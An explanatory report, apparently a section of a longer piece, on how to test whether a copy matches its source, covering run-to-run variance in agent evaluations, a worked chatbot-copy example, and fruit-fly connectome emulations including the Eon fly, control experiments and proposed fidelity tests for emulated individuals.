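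Two runs of the same source can also diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examined 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that runs on the same task often split within the first few percent of their tokens, then led to different solutions. Depending on which single run per task the researchers counted, a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A tester who compared a copy's path with the source's step by step would therefore fail a perfect copy. The source's own spread has to be the reference at every stage of the test:

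1. Score both systems on recorded states. Count differences per step and per run.
2. Let each system run freely from the same starting points, and run the source twice.
3. Hand over in mid-run, in both directions. Also hand over from the source to a new session of the source, which shows the effect of the interruption itself.
4. Start from disturbed and rare states. A tester can push a robot off its path, make a tool return an error or have a customer misunderstand an instruction. Some of these states should come from the copy's own free runs, since those are the ones it will meet. Measure how often and how fast each system recovers.
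5. Compare the distributions of outcomes, such as results, length of run and time in an unsafe state, instead of the paths.

The fourth stage can reveal differences that the first would miss. If the source and the copy each make one error per 1,000 steps, but the source recovers in 5 steps and the copy takes 50, the copy spends about ten times as long off course.

Suppose the boiler company's assistant also guides customers through repairs, and the company tests it with simulated customers on 1,000 different faults.

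| | Boiler fixed | Engineer booked | Customer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, first run | 700 | 250 | 50 |
| Source, second run | 690 | 262 | 48 |
| Copy | 700 | 190 | 110 |

The copy fixes as many boilers as the source, but more than twice as many customers give up on it. The share who give up is 6 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval of about 4 to 8, while the source's two runs differ by 0.2 points. Each conversation counts as one observation, however many turns it has, because turns in the same conversation depend on each other. The company should also check the simulated customers against real conversations, since simulated customers may be more patient than real ones.

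To find out where the copy goes wrong, the company switches from one system to the other after the tenth turn. In 600 of the 1,000 cases, the conversation lasts that long whichever system starts it.

| First ten turns | Remaining turns | Customers who give up |
|---|---|---|
| Source | New session of the source | 8% |
| Source | Copy | 9% |
| Copy | Source | 15% |
| Copy | Copy | 17% |

The copy does about as well as the source when it takes over after the source has handled the first ten turns. If the copy handles those turns and the source takes over, the source loses almost as many customers as the copy does. The company should therefore look for the fault in the copy's early turns, even though customers only give up later.

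## Testing emulated nervous systems

The tests described so far compare the behavior of two systems. An emulation of a nervous system must also work the same way as its source, so a tester has to compare their internal parts too. The best evidence on how to do this comes from fruit flies, because biologists can switch chosen neurons on or off in living flies and then do the same in a model.

### From a wiring diagram to a running model

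A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses that connect them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers make one by preserving a dead animal's brain, cutting it into slices tens of nanometers thick and imaging the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

A connectome shows which neurons connect, and by how many synapses, but not how the neurons behave. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, supplied the missing behavior with a leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest models of a neuron. They applied it to all 127,400 neurons in a connectome of the adult fly brain. Each neuron has a voltage v, which drifts back to a resting value, and an input g, which fades:

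dv/dt = (V_rest − v + g) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

V_rest is −52 millivolts (mV), T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to −52 mV. Shortly afterwards, the input g of every neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 mV per synapse if the firing neuron is excitatory and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. With these values, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at the same moment.

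All neurons in the model are identical except for their connections and whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. They do not fire without input. The model leaves out hunger, learning, hormone-like signals and gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons).

### Grades of emulation, from species to individual

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) proposed success criteria, arranged in levels, that are still in use. The lowest three levels are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines the two, and none of these is an emulation yet.

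| Level | What the emulation must do |
|---|---|
| 3. Functional | Produce a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as sleeping and waking states |
| 4. Species generic | Produce the full range of the species' typical behavior and its capacity to learn |
| 5. Individual | Produce activity characteristic of one particular brain, and keep most of its memories and skills |
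| 6a. Social role | Fill a particular social role; at the limit, people who know the person can't tell the two apart |

Two further levels concern consciousness and personal identity, which Sandberg and Bostrom leave aside as philosophical.

At level 5, the emulation must be "more similar to the activity of the original brain than any other brain". This could mean that the emulation resembles the original more than it resembles any other brain, or that it resembles the original more than any other brain does. Suppose an emulation of fly A differs from A by 5 points on some measure and from fly B by 8, while A and B differ from each other by 4. The emulation passes on the first reading because it is closer to A than to B, but it fails on the second because B is closer to A than the emulation is. A tester should require both. Even then, the criterion sets no limit on how far the emulation may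 be from its source, so the tester still needs a margin.

Noise and chaos would make two runs differ, so Sandberg and Bostrom ask that an emulation's behavior stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise, not that it repeat the original exactly. A tester has to estimate that range by testing the source repeatedly.

### One tuned response and 164 predictions

Shiu and colleagues took every parameter from earlier work except the 0.275 mV per synapse, which they chose using one feeding response. When a fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. The team set the parameter so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict the results of other experiments.

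The largest experiment activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, using flies whose chosen neurons respond to red light. The model had predicted which types would make the proboscis segment lift.

| | Segment lifted | Segment didn't lift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 92 | 106 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but a model that never predicted a lift would be right for 87%, because most types have no effect on the proboscis. The more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, with one false alarm. These results depended on how strongly the researchers stimulated the model's neurons. Raising the rate from 50 to 200 firings a second added five false alarms.

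The model also predicted that silencing any of six neuron types would make thirsty flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water, and experiments confirmed this for five. It predicted no effect for five other types and was right about four. Recordings from living flies supported some less obvious predictions. For example, two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron involved in grooming, by 103 and 78 synapses, but the model correctly predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate it.

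Experiments agreed with 91% of the model's 164 predictions, or 84% without the large activation experiment. Some of these experiments predate the model, so not all 164 were forecasts. The exact wiring mattered, since MN9 responded to sugar in only 1 of 100 versions with shuffled connection weights. One error involved Phantom, a type of neuron that triggers the proboscis in real flies but not in the model, probably because it works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Inhibition has no effect on a model neuron that is already silent.

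Interventions like these test a model more thoroughly than observing familiar behavior does, because many different circuits can produce the same behavior. Suppose sugar could activate MN9 through neuron A or neuron B. Models using either route would extend the proboscis in response to sugar, but only the model using A would stop if the tester silenced A. If 20 neurons might be involved, silencing each in turn gives 20 results, compared with one from watching the fly eat. The tester also has to know which part of the model corresponds to which neuron in the animal, a mapping that an emulation is supposed to include.

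### The Eon fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked toward food, stopped to groom off virtual dust and then ate. Eon's chief executive said the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a combination of existing models.

| Part of the fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
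| Brain | Shiu and colleagues' model |
| Vision | A separate model based on the connectome, which had little influence on behavior |
| Commands to turn, walk, groom or eat | A few neurons in the brain model, translated by rules the team chose by hand |
| Movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Body | A published physical model with 87 joints |

The brain and body exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. The connectome influenced when the fly turned, groomed or ate, but not how it coordinated its six legs. A real fly's brain sends commands to the body through more than 1,000 descending neurons, but this interface used only a few. The team had also worked on escape and backward walking, but the video showed neither.

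Eon Systems acknowledged these limits, adding that internal states, learning and hormonal changes were largely missing and that the result did not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's whole range of behavior. Its announcement was bolder, stating that the brain model predicted motor behavior with 95% accuracy, a claim repeated in Human Progress' *The First Multi Behavior Brain Upload*. This figure probably comes from the activation experiment, where always predicting no lift would have scored 87%.

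The Carboncopies Foundation, where Linssen and Koene work, replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body model that can already walk can turn a badly timed or even random signal into a normal step. The simulated fly's surroundings were also so simple that it may have had only one sensible action at each moment. The foundation wants testers to check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, not whether the simulated fly reaches its food.

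The criticism of the demonstration is sound, and Eon's own description of the controllers supports it. The foundation's alternative is not yet fully practical. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Testers can compare the neurons they can record and use interventions for the rest.

Eon Systems also said it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and expected to share it "in the medium-term future". It does not seem to have published one by early December 2026.

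### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Brunton and colleagues built their worm-controlled fly as a warning about demonstrations of this kind. They fed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body into the worm connectome's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. They trained a separate artificial network, the decoder, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The training used reinforcement learning to reproduce the joint movements of real walking flies, and left the 302-neuron connectome unchanged.

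The worm has no legs, and it has fewer neurons in total than a fly has leg motor neurons. The decoder must have learned everything specific to walking like a fly. If a wrong connectome and a right one can both produce realistic walking after such training, realistic walking is no evidence that the connectome is right.

Brunton and colleagues also said that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome, but they did not test this. The paper's reviewers asked them to try a random network, a shuffled connectome and simpler dynamical systems. One reviewer pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm. If so, the method might fail for behavior that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. These objections don't undermine the main warning, but they mean the experiment can't show how much the worm's wiring contributed.

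Another reviewer asked how the researchers would have recognized that the model was meaningless if they hadn't known in advance. Anyone who tests a fly connectome in a fly body lacks that knowledge and needs controls to tell whether the model is meaningless.

### Wrong wiring, held-out behavior and other controls

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran several of these controls. They used a connectome of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, and kept Shiu and colleagues' parameters. They used fixed rules instead of a trained decoder to link this network to a simulated body. Twenty simulated flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions, then searched nine arenas containing 32 odor sources.

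| Version | Odor sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured connectome | 95% |
| Rewired connectome, with each neuron's number of connections unchanged | 18% |
| Mushroom body (a center for learning about odors) removed | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Earlier leg commands replayed without the senses, from a start turned by 30° | 2% |

The contrast with the rewired network provides the evidence the worm experiment lacked. The replay shows that the fly was responding to its surroundings rather than following a fixed route.

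But another of their controls shows that this task required little of the connectome. A hand-written rule multiplied the difference in odor between left and right by a single number from the network, the balance between neurons that promote approach and those that promote avoidance. In a separate arena with three sources, the researchers replaced this number with a constant close to its normal value. The fly without a mushroom body then reached all three sources in every run, and the rewired fly reached 2.55 on average. The measured wiring supplied a suitable number, but the rule determined which way the fly turned. A tester should therefore also replace the emulated part with the simplest substitute that might work, such as a constant or a short script.

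Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways with known functions without the simulated body, using pass criteria they had set in advance. Seven passed and also stopped working when rewired. The criterion for DNa02, a steering neuron, was poor because it did not test which way the fly would turn. It required that activating the neuron on one side produce more leg activity on that side, which it did. In the simulated body, however, extra activity on one side turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns toward it.

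A model can also be tested on held-out behavior, which nobody used to build or tune it. The researchers added a learning rule that weakens certain synapses when an odor coincides with punishment. After training, none of 20 simulated flies approached the odor, as one would expect from real flies. But flies that received the punishment without the odor avoided it too, so they had not learned to associate the odor with punishment. In the model, 68% of the neurons that encode odors responded to any odor, compared with 5–10% in real flies, and most of them were active even without one. When the researchers reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15%, only the flies that had received odor and punishment together avoided the odor. Testing only the flies trained on both would have made the original model appear to have learned the association.

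### Doing the task and matching its details

A copy of a nervous system can perform a task and still differ from its source in how it does so. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) measured task performance and similarity to the source separately, using a simulation of the circuits a fly uses for walking. The source was a published model with 4,604 neurons, and the copy was a version that other researchers had cut to 148. It kept one input neuron, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, which link input to output.

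They reported three quantities:

- The task loss is how far the copy's score for rhythmic activity falls below the source's, averaged over runs. If the copy scores higher, the loss for that run is zero.
- The failure rate is the share of runs in which the copy's score falls below the published minimum of 0.5.
- The fidelity distance measures differences in details such as frequency, timing between muscles and strength, in either direction.

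They compared the models in 32 runs with different random parameters, none of which they had used to search for smaller circuits.

| Neurons kept | Average task loss | Largest loss in one run | Failed runs | Fidelity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 (no interneurons) | 0.912 | 1.000 | 32 | 2.950 |
| 148 (published circuit) | 0.017 | 0.332 | 0 | 0.414 |
| 149 (one more interneuron) | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.373 |

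The published circuit easily met the researchers' limit of 0.05 on average loss. But one run had a loss of 0.332, about 60% of the total over all 32 runs. A tester who needed every run to be within 0.05 would reject this copy. Seeing no failures in 32 runs is also weak evidence, because the true failure rate could still be about 9%.

Adding one interneuron removed nearly all of the remaining task loss but reduced the fidelity distance by only a tenth. Most of the remaining difference was therefore in details that the task score does not measure. The reduced circuit reportedly keeps the walking rhythm, but the rhythm's frequency no longer varies with stimulus strength as it does in the full model, so a test at one strength would miss this difference.

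Mahdavi and colleagues searched for small circuits under two requirements, one for the average rhythm of active motor neurons and one for how many motor neurons were rhythmic. The best circuits they found contained 11 different neurons besides the input and motor neurons, but shared only three of them. A circuit simplified for one behavior may therefore lack neurons that another behavior needs. These results compare one simulation with another, so they don't show how well either matches a living fly.

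### A test battery for an emulated person

Nobody can yet build an emulation of a person, but Linssen and Koene have outlined how to test one. Their proposed tests cover several levels, because a match at one level doesn't guarantee a match at another.

| Level | Examples of tests |
|---|---|
| Network activity | Firing rates, intervals between spikes, synchrony, responses to stimuli |
| Perception and movement | Mazes, mental rotation, placing pegs in a board, playing an instrument |
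| Memory and reasoning | Recalling items after a delay, planning puzzles, naming the ink color of a conflicting color word |
| Language and social skills | Retelling a story, describing a picture, understanding other people's thoughts |
| The individual | Specific personal memories, skills in the person's own field |

Tests at the first level can catch faults in the simulation itself. For example, if a computer updates the simulated neurons at intervals that are too long, the neurons may start firing in step when real ones wouldn't.

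Each test compares the emulation with the original person, so the emulation has to share that person's impairments, such as dyslexia. If a woman reads between 85 and 95 words a minute across repeated tests, an emulation of her that reads 130 fails, even if its user is pleased with the faster speed. Each test also needs its own limit on how far the emulation can differ from the person, so that better reading can't make up for worse planning.

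Linssen and Koene ask that each test be reliable, so that repeating it gives consistent results, and valid, so that it measures what it is supposed to measure. They consider a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient. They also suggest running it immediately after the upload, because life without a biological body might change the person's goals and personality.

As with survey simulations, an emulation of a typical person could score well on most of these tests when compared with anyone near the average, but not on the tests of personal memories. Current methods of mapping a brain at this resolution destroy it, so researchers also have to test the original person at least twice before the scan.

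### One animal's wiring and other animals' behavior

None of the fly models described here could have shown individual fidelity. Shiu and colleagues took the wiring from one fly and tested their predictions on groups of other flies, usually 10 to 50 per experiment. The controllers that moved Eon's fly were also trained on other flies. Such comparisons can show that a model behaves like a typical fly, which corresponds to Sandberg and Bostrom's levels 3 and 4. Level 5 requires the connectome and the behavioral data to come from the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues describe data that align structure and function from one individual as "exceptionally rare".

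A difference between two models doesn't establish a difference between the individuals they copy, either. In Shiu and colleagues' model, sugar-sensing neurons that fire 100 times a second strongly activate MN9. In Minnick and colleagues' model, which uses the same parameters with another fly's connectome, MN9 stays silent at that rate and fires only about twice a second when the input doubles. The laboratories also imaged and processed the brains differently, and in one part of the brain the newer connectome has only about a fifth as many recorded synapses per neuron as an earlier one. With one connectome from each method, nobody can tell how much of the difference in MN9 activity comes from the flies.

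A test of individual fidelity in flies could proceed as follows:

1. Record the behavior of 20 flies on several days, and keep only measures on which each fly is consistent and the flies differ from one another.
2. Scan all 20 brains with the same equipment, and reconstruct some of them twice to see how much the procedure itself varies.
3. Build the 20 emulations by identical rules, without using the recorded behavior, and put them all in the same simulated body.
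4. Have someone who doesn't know which emulation came from which fly match them by behavior, using each fly once.
5. Silence or activate the same neurons in all the emulations, and compare the results with any such experiments on the original flies before the scan.

If the matching in step 4 were guesswork, the expected number of correct matches would be one, and four or more would occur about 2% of the time. The control copies here are other flies' emulations, which are a much stricter control than a worm. Each emulation also has to be within a margin of its own fly, because a correctly matched emulation could still be a poor copy.

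Learned behavior would be an especially good test because the researchers can decide what each fly learns. They could train half the flies to avoid one odor and half to avoid another before scanning them, then check which odor each emulation avoids. A generic fly model would match the training only about half the time. An emulation could fail this test even if its connectome were accurate, because learning can change the strength of a synapse without changing the number of synapses. Linssen and Koene warn that synapses missed during reconstruction could also erase or distort memories. If the emulations otherwise behaved like normal flies but avoided the wrong odor half the time, they would have reproduced behavior typical of the species without what each fly had learned.
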